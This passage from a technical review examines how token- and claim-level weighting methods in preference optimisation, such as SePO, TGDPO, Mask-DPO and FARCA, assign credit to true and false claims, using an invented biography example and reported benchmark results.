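The results suggest that these two changes matter more than the mask. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a judge model to compare answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4-turbo's answers, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' preference for long answers. LLaMA2-Chat-7B reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.4% with SePO and 7.8% with DPO, but also 13.6% with SimPO, which averages log-probabilities without a reference model and keeps every token. When Yang and colleagues varied the share of tokens that SePO keeps, the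 win rate rose from 8.4% with a tenth of the tokens to 14.8% with half of them and then levelled off, so dropping the other half made little difference.

The mask may be more useful on poor data. On an older dataset with weaker responses, DPO, SimPO and two other methods all made LLaMA2-Chat-13B worse, while SePO raised the model's length-controlled win rate from 8.4% to 8.8%. On maths and coding, SePO did best in only 40% of comparisons. Yang and colleagues suspect that skipping tokens interrupts the logic the model should learn.

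TGDPO uses the same kind of score for soft weights. If $\hat r_t$ is $\beta$ times the token's log-ratio under a model already trained with DPO, the margin is

$$m_{\text{TGDPO}} = \beta\Big(\sum_t (1+\alpha\hat r_t^{w})\,a_t^{w} - \sum_t (1-\alpha\hat r_t^{l})\,a_t^{l}\Big)$$

and the loss is again $-\log\sigma(m_{\text{TGDPO}})$. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly the scores count. A chosen token that DPO made more likely gets extra credit, and a rejected token that DPO made less likely gets extra blame.

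Suppose a chosen answer says that Lena Tarvik was born in 1948, and the DPO model made "1948" less likely. Under Zhu and colleagues' loss, the token's own gradient still raises its probability, only by less, because their derivation requires positive weights. They write, however, that the loss will progressively lower that probability. The reduction in weight also looks tiny, since a token that DPO made about 150 times less likely keeps a weight of 0.975 with their main settings ($\alpha = 0.5$, and $\beta = 0.01$ in the scores).

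If the code follows the formula, it is hard to see how such small adjustments could produce these results. When Zhu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct until the loss stopped falling, its AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 43.9% with TGDPO but only 30.7% with DPO, about the same as before training. TGDPO did almost as well, at 42.8%, when it used scores from a much weaker DPO model. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but it could also mean that the exact scores don't matter much.

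The derivation also drops a term that depends on the prefixes. This changes how training balances the pairs against each other, because the term is an offset that differs from pair to pair and changes the size of each pair's update. Zhu and colleagues argue that dropping it is harmless because it does not depend on the model being trained, but that is right only for a single pair, where a constant offset does not change which updates raise the margin.

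TIS-DPO compares two models with opposite preferences instead of comparing a trained model with its reference. Dutulescu and colleagues, who used it as a baseline, trained one model with DPO and the other with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. They limited the log ratio of the two models' probabilities to between −0.5 and 1.5, which keeps a few tokens from dominating the loss.

### Why token rewards are not unique

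SePO and TGDPO both treat a token's log-ratio as its reward. However, many different token rewards lead to the same preferences between whole responses. Given any token rewards $r_t$, one can define

$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(x, y_{\le t}) - \Phi(x, y_{<t})$$

where $\Phi$ is any function of the prefix that equals zero at the end of a response. Over a whole response, the added terms cancel except for $-\Phi(x)$, which both responses share.

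Suppose the Tarvik answer has the right profession, the wrong year and the true sentence about seawater, and each true sentence gets a reward of 1. Suppose also that $\Phi$ is 1 immediately after the wrong year and 0 everywhere else.

| Sentence | Reward for truth | Equivalent reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lena Tarvik was a marine chemist. | 1 | 1 |
| She was born in 1948. | 0 | 1 |
| She studied how seawater absorbs carbon dioxide. | 1 | 0 |
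| Total | 2 | 2 |

In the last column, the false sentence gets the point and the true sentence after it gets nothing. Any other sentence that follows the wrong year also loses a point, so every possible answer keeps the same total. No amount of data on whole responses could show which column is right.

An ideal model's log-ratios belong to this family because they include the change in value as well as the reward. Yang and colleagues drop the value terms because they cancel over a whole response, but they don't cancel for a single token. In the earlier example with invented values, the three sentences of this answer had advantages of 0.2, −1.1 and 0.5. A method that ranks sentences by advantage puts the one about seawater well above the one about her profession, although both are true and earn the same reward.

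The ranking is still not arbitrary, because any two given models always produce the same log-ratios. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues adopt them as a convention for Se-DPO, while acknowledging that other decompositions exist. The ranking can also be useful, since an ideal model's log-ratio is proportional to the token's advantage. But a method that keeps the top 30% of tokens is not keeping the 30% with the most reward, and the tokens it drops may have been harmful or informative.

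Real models are also far from ideal. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which log-ratios gave too much weight to punctuation and line breaks. They also found that the ranking of tokens kept changing during training. In one Se-DPO run, only 33.6% of the tokens ranked in the top fifth early in training were still there at the end, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

SePO can make a model worse if it ranks tokens badly. When Yang and colleagues trained its scoring model on less than 40% of the data, a 1.1-billion-parameter chat model ended up worse than it was before training.

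### Divergence terms and learned weights

A log-ratio covers only the token that appears in the training text. TDPO adds a term that compares the trained and reference models' probabilities for every possible next token at each position. In principle, this could limit the drift toward answers that neither response contains, such as a third birth year. TDPO still weights all the log-ratios equally, regardless of how important each token is.

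SparsePO weights both the log-ratios and a token-level divergence term. A small network computes the weights for each token from the reference model's internal activations, and a weight can be exactly zero. The network trains together with the language model on the preference loss and is not used at inference.

Christopoulou and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-2 Large, which they trained to write positive film reviews. About 80% of the log-ratio weights were zero at the start of training, but as little as 20% were zero by the end. They suggest that the network first finds the most informative words and then gradually adds others. The learned weights let the model move further from the reference model than the baselines did, but simpler weights computed directly from the reference model's activations earned rewards at least as high.

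The zero weights don't quite fit the theory. Christopoulou and colleagues assume in deriving their loss that each weight stays above some small positive number, because the solution divides by the weight. A more serious concern for factual accuracy is that the network trains on the preference loss, so it learns weights that widen the margin. If "1948" helps separate chosen answers from rejected ones, a higher weight on it widens the margin whether or not the year is right.

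Se-DPO recomputes its weights at each step, after a warm-up period of plain DPO. A small network sets them from two inputs: the size of the token's current log-ratio, and the entropy of the reference model's prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. Zhao and colleagues justify these inputs statistically. If a log-ratio is a noisy measurement of a token's true reward $r_t^*$, with noise variance $\sigma_t^2$, the weights that give the least noisy margin for a fixed amount of signal satisfy

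$$c_t \propto \frac{|r_t^*|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

Entropy stands in for the noise, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.86 in their data.

This rule can give facts too little weight. If the reference model can't predict the year after "She was born in", the entropy there is high. For log-ratios of equal size, the rule gives the year less weight than a word at a low-entropy position. The small network does not have to follow the rule exactly, so the effect in practice is uncertain.

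Updating the weights seems to make a large difference. With one set of preference labels, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 50.6% after Se-DPO, compared with 41.2% for a version with static weights and 40.8% for DPO. But its score on MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, fell from 7.9 out of 10 before training to 6.9 after Se-DPO, whereas DPO raised it to 8.2.

### Weights from gradients, attention and position

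GAW-PO starts from the fact that a rejected response can contain text worth keeping. For each rejected token, Dutulescu and colleagues compute the gradient that would make the token more likely, and take its inner product with the gradient of the chosen response. They do the same with the average gradient over all chosen responses and use the larger of the two results, $s_t$. A high $s_t$ means that penalizing the token would work against the chosen text, so the token gets a smaller weight:

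$$c_t^{l} = \sigma\Big(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\Big)$$

The input to $\sigma$ lies between −1 and 1, so the weights on rejected tokens lie between 0.27 and 0.73. This reduces the usual penalty on every rejected token by at least a quarter but never removes it. Chosen tokens keep a weight of 1, so a false year in a chosen answer gets full credit.

Part of GAW-PO's benefit comes from weakening the penalty on rejected tokens. At a small $\beta$ of 0.002, plain DPO lost almost all its performance, while GAW-PO averaged 47.8 over 11 benchmarks. Giving all rejected tokens the same weight of 0.489 reached 45.7, and random weights reached 44.5. GAW-PO's token-specific weights therefore added about two points over equal weights.

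At the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, GAW-PO averaged 42.0 and DPO averaged 41.0. The learning rate confounds this comparison, because Dutulescu and colleagues set it five times higher for GAW-PO than for DPO.

Their three printed examples, all rejected responses, are more direct evidence of how credit is assigned for errors. The larger weights tend to fall where the response first goes wrong, and the text that follows from the error gets smaller ones. In the Tarvik answer, this would put more blame on "1948" than on the age of 32 computed from it, without anyone labelling the error. The weights also depend on context. For example, the word "acid" has a low weight where it is correct and a high one where it is wrong. AAO, a related method, compares tokens by their input embeddings, which ignore context. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that it can therefore treat a wrong number in a calculation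 as shared text just because the same number appears somewhere in the chosen response. Three examples are not much evidence, but the pattern would be easy to check on a larger set of labelled errors.

Huang and colleagues prompt the reference model to output a single letter indicating which of the two responses is better. They weight each response token by the last layer's attention from that letter to the token, averaged over both orders of presentation. They then rescale the weights to average one within each response.

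The words with the highest average weights include "Yes", "No", "True" and "False". Such words are relevant to judging an answer, but a judge's attention to "True" doesn't indicate whether "True" was the right answer, so the high weights don't mean the method detects truth.

After this training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 60.8%, compared with 49.0% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder prompts, it scored slightly below DPO (52.1% against 54.0%). When Huang and colleagues instead asked the model to rate in words how important each part of a response was, the resulting version scored 58.0% on AlpacaEval and 61.4% on Arena-Hard, although it used only about 10,000 training pairs. Evidently, quite different weights can produce similar gains.

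Researchers disagree on what a large weight should mean. Huang and colleagues apply a stricter penalty when an important token drifts from the reference, because the model can gain more by exploiting it. Zhao and colleagues argue instead that important tokens should be free to move further.

D2PO and OTPO use simpler signals. D2PO's weights decay with position, so earlier tokens count more. This has some appeal if early errors harm later text, but it also gives an opening phrase more weight than a wrong date in the last sentence. OTPO derives its weights from distances between the model's internal vectors for the tokens, which, unlike input embeddings, reflect context.

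### Separate losses for parts of a response

HiPO divides each response into a restatement of the question, the reasoning and the answer. It computes a DPO loss for each part and another for the whole response, then adds them up:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_k w_k\big[-\log\sigma(m_k)\big]$$

Here $m_k$ is the margin over part $k$ alone, so each part has its own multiplier $\sigma(-m_k)$. If the model already separates the two restatements well, their update shrinks, but the updates for the reasoning and the answer stay the same size. In the common form, which uses a weighted sum inside one margin, one easy part can shrink the update for every part.

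The developer can also train on a single part of the response by masking the loss on the rest. Kachroo and colleagues tried this with two models on five sets of maths problems. Training only on the answer part lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average accuracy by more than six points and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's by about two. Training only on the restated question raised Qwen's average by 4.5 points but lowered Llama's by about two.

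Answer-only training lowered performance, which suggests a risk in masking part of a response. The reasoning stayed in the prefix, so the model learned which answer to prefer after the reasoning it was given, but was not directly trained to improve that reasoning. At test time, it had to write the reasoning itself. However, the experiment does not isolate this effect, because GPT-4.1 had rewritten all the training responses to fit the three parts. One of the five tests also has only 30 problems, and its scores changed by as much as 11 points.

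### Masking the most frequent tokens

Saini and colleagues use the simplest rule, which gives zero weight to any token type that makes up more than 0.2% of the tokens in the chosen and rejected responses of the first 4,000 training pairs. This removes about 50 types from the loss, mostly punctuation, formatting marks and words such as "the" and "and".

They tested how much these tokens reveal about preferences by giving parts of responses from Anthropic's dataset of human preferences to PairRM, a model that predicts which of two responses people prefer.

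| Text that PairRM compared | Agreement with the human label |
|---|---|
| Complete responses | 67.8% |
| Frequent tokens only | 51.7% |
| Responses without frequent tokens | 61.4% |
| Responses without an equal number of random tokens | 56.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the frequent tokens by themselves carry almost no signal that PairRM can use. Deleting them still lowered agreement by 6.4 points, possibly because they carry information in context or because PairRM has trouble with broken sentences, as Saini and colleagues acknowledge.

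The audit also looked for token types that occur more often in either chosen or rejected responses, and tested whether the pattern held in new pairs. It held about four to five times as strongly for the types the mask keeps as for those it excludes. Neither test measures whether a token is correct in context. The digits of birth years, for instance, probably occur about equally often in right and wrong years.

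This matters because some digits are frequent enough to mask. In an appendix, Saini and colleagues list the tokens that exceed the threshold in another preference dataset, and for Qwen2.5 these include the digits 0 to 5. The list in the main text has no digits, so the mask used in training may have been different. Qwen2.5 writes numbers one digit at a time. If the chosen answer has 1951 and the rejected one has 1948, a mask on 0 to 5 would remove the "5" and the "4", where the years first differ, and the final "1". Of the digits that differ, only the "8" would remain, so the loss would push the model away from ending "194" with an 8 but would not directly push it toward 1951.

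The results are also sensitive to the threshold. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, masking about 50 types gave a length-controlled win rate of 53.1%, versus 50.4% for DPO with no mask. Masking about 25 types gave 48.2% and masking about 100 gave 42.7%, both worse than DPO. A mask on 50 random types scored 50.2%, but this is a poor control because 50 random types cover so little text that masking them would leave the loss almost unchanged. By the paper's count, it takes roughly 21,000 random types to cover as much text as the 52 most frequent ones.

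### A common comparison on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct

Saini and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several of these methods. For each prompt, the model generated five responses, and a reward model picked the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49.72% | 52.1% |
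| TDPO | 49.90% | 53.0% |
| SePO | 50.60% | 52.3% |
| SparsePO | 51.10% | 52.6% |
| TGDPO | 51.40% | 52.8% |
| Frequency mask | 52.78% | 53.4% |

The paper reports uncertainties of about 0.5 to 0.7 points for these numbers but doesn't explain how it calculated them. A simple win rate near 50% on 805 prompts has a standard error of 1.8 points. Comparing methods on the same prompts should be more precise, but the order of the middle four is still uncertain. On Arena-Hard, all six methods are within 1.3 points of each other.

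The TGDPO row may describe a method other than TGDPO. Saini and colleagues describe their version as penalizing the divergence between the two models at each token, whereas Zhu and colleagues weight the log-ratios by scores from a DPO model.

Results for the same method also vary a lot between papers. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Saini and colleagues found TDPO about level with DPO (50.0% and 50.4%). Huang and colleagues, using the same starting model, measured 37.7% for TDPO and 49.0% for DPO, an 11-point gap that is larger than the whole spread in the table. The two groups used different preference labels and judges. Tuning may explain part of the difference, because Huang and colleagues took DPO's settings from an earlier search for the best values but had no such search for TDPO.

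### Importance to a preference and truth

None of these comparisons measures factual accuracy or how a model continues after an error. The main tests of SePO, TGDPO, Se-DPO, AttentionPO and the frequency mask are all chat benchmarks, which do not check an answer's claims against a reference document or make a model continue from an inserted false sentence.

Dutulescu and colleagues came closest to testing factual accuracy, using two multiple-choice tests. In their main comparison, GAW-PO scored 67.9% and DPO 66.9% on MMLU, which covers many school and professional subjects. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, GAW-PO scored 29.8% and DPO 33.3%, compared with 31.5% before training. Choosing between given options also differs considerably from writing a biography, where the model decides which claims to make. Kachroo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the factual correctness of answers as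 part of a broader accuracy score, but only for maths problems. Neither group inserted errors.

A chat win rate can't fill this gap because the judge's single verdict on a whole answer also reflects style, completeness and instruction following. A model can therefore win more often while making just as many false claims. The judge may also not know the facts. If one answer gives Tarvik's birth year as 1948 and another reads "I don't know the year", a judge without a reference may well prefer the more specific answer.

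The win rate is even weaker evidence about recovery because the models write their answers from scratch, as in the Mask-DPO tests. The trained models already exist, so testing them on inserted errors would take little compute compared with training them.

Better tests would still leave a problem with the weights, because a token can be important to a preference without being true. In the film reviews that Christopoulou and colleagues studied, DPO gave high log-ratios to words that express an opinion, such as "pretty" in "pretty good". Those are the right words to reward if the goal is a positive review, whether or not the review describes the film accurately.

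The same logic can reward errors in factual answers. Suppose judges often prefer a confident date to an admission of ignorance, and the chosen answer contains the false date "1948". A DPO model trained on these judgments gives specific years high log-ratios. SePO would then probably keep "1948" among its top 30% of tokens, and TGDPO would give it a weight above 1. Both methods would concentrate credit on the false year, which a truth mask would have removed.

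Weighting tokens by importance can also miss an error. If both answers wrongly begin with "She was born in 1948", the year doesn't affect which one the judge prefers, and a method that looks for differences between responses has no basis for singling it out. Mask-DPO would still penalize the error in the rejected answer.

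## Dropping mixed sentences or crediting each claim

A truth mask can flag a wrong year, but Mask-DPO labels whole sentences. In a mixed sentence such as "Lena Tarvik, a marine chemist, was born in 1948", where the profession is right and the year is wrong, both claims get the same treatment. How much harm this does depends on how many claims a sentence contains and how often they are false.

### What a sentence label costs

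Suppose every sentence makes three claims, and each claim is independently true with probability 0.8. All three are true in 51.2% of sentences ($0.8^3$) and all three are false in 0.8%, so 48% of sentences are mixed.

Sentences contain an average of 2.4 true claims each, of which 1.536 are in sentences without an error and 0.864 are in sentences with one. In a chosen answer, Mask-DPO discards the 0.864, which is 36% of the true claims. In a rejected answer, it lowers the probability of the 0.864 true claims along with that of 0.6 false ones.

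The table compares this with other rules. It counts claims for one chosen and one rejected sentence, assuming that both answers are equally accurate.

| Rule | True claims pushed up | True claims pushed down | False claims pushed up | False claims pushed down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mask-DPO | 1.536 | 0.864 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Drop mixed sentences from both answers | 1.536 | 0 | 0 | 0.024 |
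| Mask by claim | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Here Mask-DPO still pushes more true claims up than down. In general, a true claim's sentence is error-free only if the other $n-1$ claims in it are also true, which has probability $p^{n-1}$. With three claims per sentence, Mask-DPO pushes more true claims down than up when accuracy $p$ is below about 71%.

Chosen answers are usually more accurate than rejected ones. If 90% of claims are true in the chosen answer and 60% in the rejected one, the chosen answer loses only 19% of its true claims. In the rejected answer, training pushes down an average of 1.152 true claims per sentence, along with 1.2 false ones.

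Real sentences may make fewer than three checkable claims. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for checking long answers. VeriScore, which checks claims, extracted 33.6 claims per answer, while the paper's own method checked 17.5 sentences per answer, so sentences averaged roughly two claims. If each sentence makes two claims and 80% of claims are true, a chosen answer loses 20% of its true claims, and a rejected answer has 0.8 true claims pushed down for every false one.

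Labelling whole sentences also favours those with fewer claims. If each claim independently has an 80% chance of being correct, a sentence with one claim stays in the chosen answer 80% of the time, but one with five claims stays only 33% of the time. Training on the remaining sentences could teach a model to write simpler sentences with fewer details. Mask-DPO's biographies did contain fewer claims after training, though there are other possible reasons.

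### Clustered errors

If false claims tend to occur together, fewer sentences are mixed, and if they always did, a sentence label would be exact. Suppose the three claims are either all true or all false in half of all sentences, and the other half are as before. Then only 24% of sentences are mixed, the chosen answer loses 18% of its true claims, and the rejected answer has 0.432 true claims pushed down for every 0.6 false ones.

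Spread-out errors have the opposite effect. If no sentence has more than one false claim, 60% of sentences are mixed and the chosen answer loses half its true claims.

Both patterns are plausible. A model trained on little text about Lena Tarvik may get everything about her wrong. But professions are easier to learn than birth years, so it may typically get her profession right and her birth year wrong.

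*MUCH*, a benchmark by Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2025), provides some evidence that errors cluster in certain answers. It contains 4,873 short answers to factual questions, written by four small models in four languages and split into an average of 4.26 fragments. At least one fragment was false in 60.4% of the answers, and in those answers about half of the fragments were false, so about 30% of all fragments were false. If errors were independent at that rate, about 78% of answers would contain at least one.

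The answers average 24.5 tokens, about the length of a sentence. Dropping every answer with an error would lose about 43% of the true fragments. This is still a large loss, but it is less than the 69% that would be lost if errors were independent, because errors cluster in the same answers. These numbers are only a rough guide to real sentences, because the fragments begin at function words and punctuation marks and are often smaller than a claim.

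### Credit for each claim in FARCA

The most direct test of claim-level credit comes from reinforcement learning. In *FARCA*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions that require several facts, with Wikipedia passages as evidence. In a pilot with 100 questions, reasoning steps often mixed true and false claims, so giving each step a single credit gave a substantial share of the claims credit with the wrong sign.

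Their method changes GRPO, which normally gives every token in an answer the same advantage $A$:

1. GPT-4o splits each sentence of the model's reasoning into claims and copies the words that express each one. In "Marie Curie was a famous chemist, physicist, and writer", the claim that she was a physicist gets only the word "physicist".
2. A verifier scores how well the evidence supports each claim. FARCA rescales the score to a number $r$ between −1 (unsupported) and 1 (supported).
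3. The verifier scores the claim again without the evidence sentence most similar to it. If $\Delta$ is the change in $r$, the verdict's reliability is $w = \sigma((\Delta - 0.16)/0.2)$. A large change suggests that the verdict was based on the evidence.
4. The claim's tokens get a new advantage:

$$A_{\text{claim}} = (1-w)\,A + w\,r\,|A|$$

A token that belongs to several claims gets their average, and a token outside any claim keeps $A$. The reliability-weighted scores also count toward the reward for the whole answer.

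Suppose an answer with $A = 1$ contains the sentence about Tarvik's profession and birth year. Let $w$ be 0.8 for both claims, with $r = 0.9$ for the profession and $r = -0.9$ for the year. The profession's tokens get an advantage of 0.92 and the year's tokens get −0.52. If every token in the sentence got the average of the two, 0.20, training would make "1948" more likely.

FARCA can therefore penalize a false claim in a good answer, whereas a loss mask can only ignore it. But a claim's credit can change sign only if $w$ is above one half. During training, $w$ exceeded one half for only 36.3% of claims, and the credit changed sign for 10.7%.

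The reliability weight may also be too low for false claims. If the passage gives Tarvik's birth year as 1951, the verifier should give "1948" a low score. If the sentence with the birth year is removed, the passage still doesn't support 1948, so the score may stay low. FARCA would then treat a correct verdict as unreliable. This depends on whether the verifier scores missing evidence as neutral or as a lack of support.

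### Results with two small models

Xie and colleagues tested FARCA on two 3-billion-parameter models. The table gives the Qwen2.5 model's average score on four hallucination benchmarks and its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

| Training | Hallucination benchmarks | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO on the same data | 23.21 | 53.2% |
| FARCA | 25.36 | 63.2% |
| FARCA, credit spread over whole sentences | 24.40 | 61.0% |
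| FARCA, all verdicts treated as reliable | 24.43 | 61.4% |

The sentence-level version uses the same claims, scores and weights as FARCA but averages them over each sentence. FARCA scored 0.3 to 1.8 points higher on all four hallucination benchmarks. This supports claim-level credit, but the differences are small, and the paper reports a single result for each version. Ignoring how reliable the verdicts are lowered scores about as much as ignoring where the claims are.

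Spreading the credit also mixes the credit of true and false claims and, at the same time, gives factual credit to connecting words that would otherwise keep the answer's overall advantage. This version does not test Mask-DPO's rule either, since Mask-DPO labels a mixed sentence "false" instead of using an average.

The ten-point rise over the baseline on MATH-500 is harder to explain, because the maths problems in the training data had no factual labels and the model was trained on them with ordinary GRPO. Most of the gain remained when the credit covered whole sentences. The FARCA runs may therefore differ from the baseline in some other helpful way, which could also explain part of the gain on the hallucination benchmarks. This makes the comparison between versions of FARCA safer evidence than the comparison with the baseline.

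The Llama-3.2 model also improved, from an average of 18.03 with ordinary GRPO to 20.57, but Xie and colleagues tested the other versions only on Qwen2.5. FARCA samples new answers throughout training and has no chosen and rejected responses, so it is not a preference loss, and a claim mask in DPO could have a larger or smaller effect.

### Where a false claim begins and ends

Earlier work judged facts sentence by sentence partly because people could agree on which sentences contained errors. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked workers to mark the wrong words in a model's answers. Two workers rarely marked exactly the same words, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false or unverifiable fact. The resulting method, Fine-Grained RLHF, therefore gives a factual reward of 1 or −1 at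 the end of each sentence. It gives relevance rewards for units smaller than a sentence and a completeness reward for the whole answer.

After sentence-level training, 81.6% of sentences had no factual errors according to the reward model, compared with 78.1% after training on preferences between whole answers. The same reward model provided the sentence-level training signal, so this measure is biased towards that method. In overall comparisons of the answers, people preferred the sentence-level method in 30.5% of cases and the whole-answer method in 24.5%. The reward model was right about only 77.8% of sentences, so even noisy sentence labels seem to be useful.

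Dentan and colleagues explain why exact boundaries are hard to draw. If an answer wrongly gives a price as "$1,699", the error covers four tokens: the dollar sign, "1", the comma and "699". The dollar sign and the comma could also appear in the correct price, so whether to call them false is arbitrary.

The choice still affects what a model learns. If only the digits of "1948" are penalized, training can move probability to another year, which may also be wrong. If the penalty covers "was born in 1948", it can also teach the model not to give a birth year. That is probably better if the model doesn't know the year, but worse if it does. FARCA's instruction to copy only the most distinctive words tends to put the credit on the digits.

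Claims can also depend on each other. If a response gives a wrong birth year and correctly computes an age from it, labelling each claim separately would still penalize the age. Separate credit makes more sense for independent claims, such as a profession and a birth year.

### Noise and cost of finer labels

Wang, Du and colleagues point out that language models sometimes introduce errors when splitting a sentence into claims, by splitting it too finely or changing a claim's meaning. Their method checks simple sentences whole and complex ones in parts. On 2,468 sentences, it was about as good as VeriScore at deciding whether a sentence was supported, with a balanced accuracy (the average over both classes) of 73.8% against 74.4%. It was better at separating contradicted sentences from unverifiable ones. So a good sentence label doesn't require checking every claim, although it can't locate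 the error within the sentence.

Some claims are hard to label even for people. On the unfiltered answers in MUCH, two human annotators had an agreement of 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Dentan and colleagues then removed every answer containing a fragment that two GPT models labeled differently. This removed 24% of the answers but 39% of the fragments, because the models had more chances to disagree on longer answers. Human agreement on the remaining answers was 0.92.

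Mapping claims back to tokens causes fewer problems. Dentan and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 5% of claims had no match in the original text, and FARCA failed to match about 1.7%.

Claim labels would have to be very noisy to protect true claims less well than sentence labels do. In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, 35% of the claims that VeriScore rejected were true, so penalizing all rejected claims would push down about 0.54 true claims for every false one. In the earlier example, perfect sentence labels pushed down 1.44 true claims for every false one, or 0.8 with two claims per sentence. Sentence labels do have one advantage in chosen answers, because one detected error removes the whole sentence, including any errors the annotator missed.

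The cost of labelling is a weaker objection than it used to be. Human annotators labelled about 350 of the MUCH fragments per hour, whereas the two GPT models labelled all 34,000 for about $50. That price doesn't include searching for evidence, because each question came with a Wikipedia page. Wang, Du and colleagues found that VeriScore needed 33.6 web searches per answer, compared with 21.3 for their mostly sentence-level method.

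### Labels that the annotator is unsure about

Some claims have no reliable label. In SENTINEL, the two object detectors sometimes disagree about whether an object is in the picture. Peng and colleagues compared three ways of treating such objects.

| Treatment of uncertain objects | Descriptions with a hallucination | Object mentions that are hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 4.3% | 2.6% |
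| Count as present | 10.3% | 6.9% |
| Count as hallucinated | 8.3% | 5.0% |

Guessing either way about uncertain objects roughly doubled the share of descriptions with a hallucination, although the untrained model's rate was 52.7%. Peng and colleagues suggest that counting uncertain objects as present puts errors into the training contexts, while counting them as hallucinated produces misleading rejected sentences.

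This is good evidence for masking a claim when the annotator is unsure. Mask-DPO instead counts unverifiable sentences as false. But a mixed sentence is a different problem, because the annotator may be certain about each of its claims.

SENTINEL also shows that penalizing whole mixed sentences isn't always harmful. If a sentence mentions a real table and an imaginary dog, SENTINEL rejects the whole sentence, yet the trained model's descriptions didn't become less detailed. This is possibly because the chosen sentence continues the same description and often mentions the same real objects, so the upward and downward effects on the probability of "table" partly cancel. In Mask-DPO, they might not cancel, because the matching claim in the chosen answer might be in a mixed sentence that the mask has dropped.

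### Masking, correcting or removing the error

The simplest way to protect the true claims in a rejected answer is to mask its mixed sentences too, but this only works if errors cluster strongly. With three independent claims per sentence, 96% of the false claims are in mixed sentences, so the mask would leave almost nothing to penalize. If half of the sentences were all true or all false, as in the clustered example, the mask would still remove 48% of the false claims.

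Another option is to correct the false claim. The chosen sentence becomes "Lena Tarvik, a marine chemist, was born in 1951", and the original becomes the rejected one. The shared opening cancels in DPO, so the loss doesn't directly train the claim about her profession, and the difference between the two sentences marks the boundary of the error. RLHF-V and EAVer, described earlier, used corrections this way.

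*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) applies the same idea to a model's confidence. The model lists its claims and gives each one a probability of being true. In the preference pairs, both responses contain the same claims, but the chosen one has better probabilities and matching explanations.

Correcting a fact is riskier if the model hasn't already learned it. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (2025) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts increases hallucination. If a model has never learned Tarvik's birth year, training on the corrected sentence might teach it to state birth years it hasn't learned.

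HALT removes false claims instead. The untrained model writes several answers, and an evaluator checks each one against a reference, fragment by fragment. HALT then ranks the answers by their share of correct fragments and picks one to edit. In a biography, HALT deletes the false fragments and keeps the rest. In maths, code and medical answers, where later steps depend on earlier ones, it deletes everything from the first error on and writes "Unsure from here". The model then trains on the edited answer by ordinary fine-tuning. In the example, it would train on "Lena Tarvik was a marine chemist" and get no practice at continuing after a wrong year.

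After a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained this way on all four kinds of task, 87% of the fragments in its answers were correct, compared with 51% after training on the original reference answers. But its answers contained only 25% of the fragments a complete answer needs, about half as many as with ordinary training. HALT can be made less cautious by building the training data from the model's more accurate answers.

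Deleting errors works best for biographies. In a separate comparison with the base model, GPT-5 preferred HALT's biographies 66% of the time, but HALT's answers on the other tasks only 42–45% of the time. For these other tasks, HALT also has a version that keeps doubtful fragments and marks them as uncertain. Its answers were about as complete as those from ordinary training, and the unmarked fragments were about as accurate as those from standard HALT.

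HALT's evaluator mislabelled an average of 0.27 out of 9.58 fragments per biography, or about 3%, and 1.14 out of 7.85 lines for code, or about 15%. Fine-grained labels therefore seem much more reliable for independent facts than for steps that depend on each other.

### A reward for each claim

Liu and Wang avoid mixed sentences by having the model list its claims separately before it writes the final answer. After the training on confidence, they use GRPO with the reward

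$$R = \sum_k (z_k - 0.6)$$

where $z_k$ is 1 if claim $k$ is true and 0 if it is false. A response that breaks the format or fails checks such as relevance gets −1 instead. A true claim thus adds 0.4 and a false one subtracts 0.6, so stating a claim pays off on average only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. A model that gives 1948 a 40% chance should leave it out. Without the cost of 0.6 per claim, adding more claims could never lower the reward.

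A loss mask then excludes the stated probabilities and the reasoning about them, so that training on the truth of claims doesn't directly disturb the earlier training on confidence. The method counts each claim separately but adds the results into a single reward for the whole list. As the formula is written, a correct profession and an incorrect year in the same list therefore get the same advantage.

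Most of the improvement came before the claim-level reward. On biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 49.2% to 64.7% after the preference training on confidence, then to 65.9% after the claim-level reward. The preference pairs didn't change any claims, so much of the gain probably came from leaving out claims with low stated confidence. Choosing which claims to omit may therefore help more than rewarding the stated claims more precisely.

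### When dropping a mixed sentence is defensible

In a chosen answer, dropping a mixed sentence leaves its true claims uncredited but doesn't penalize them. Other training answers may state the same facts in sentences without errors. Few true claims are lost if sentences are short or errors cluster in a few sentences, and claims that depend on the false one may not be worth keeping. Dropping is also reasonable when the annotator can tell that a sentence contains an error but not where it is.

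Dropping mixed sentences discards too many true claims when each sentence contains many claims and their accuracy is independent. With five claims per sentence and 80% accuracy, the mask discards 59% of the true claims in a chosen answer. This loss matters most for facts about obscure people, which may appear in only one training answer.

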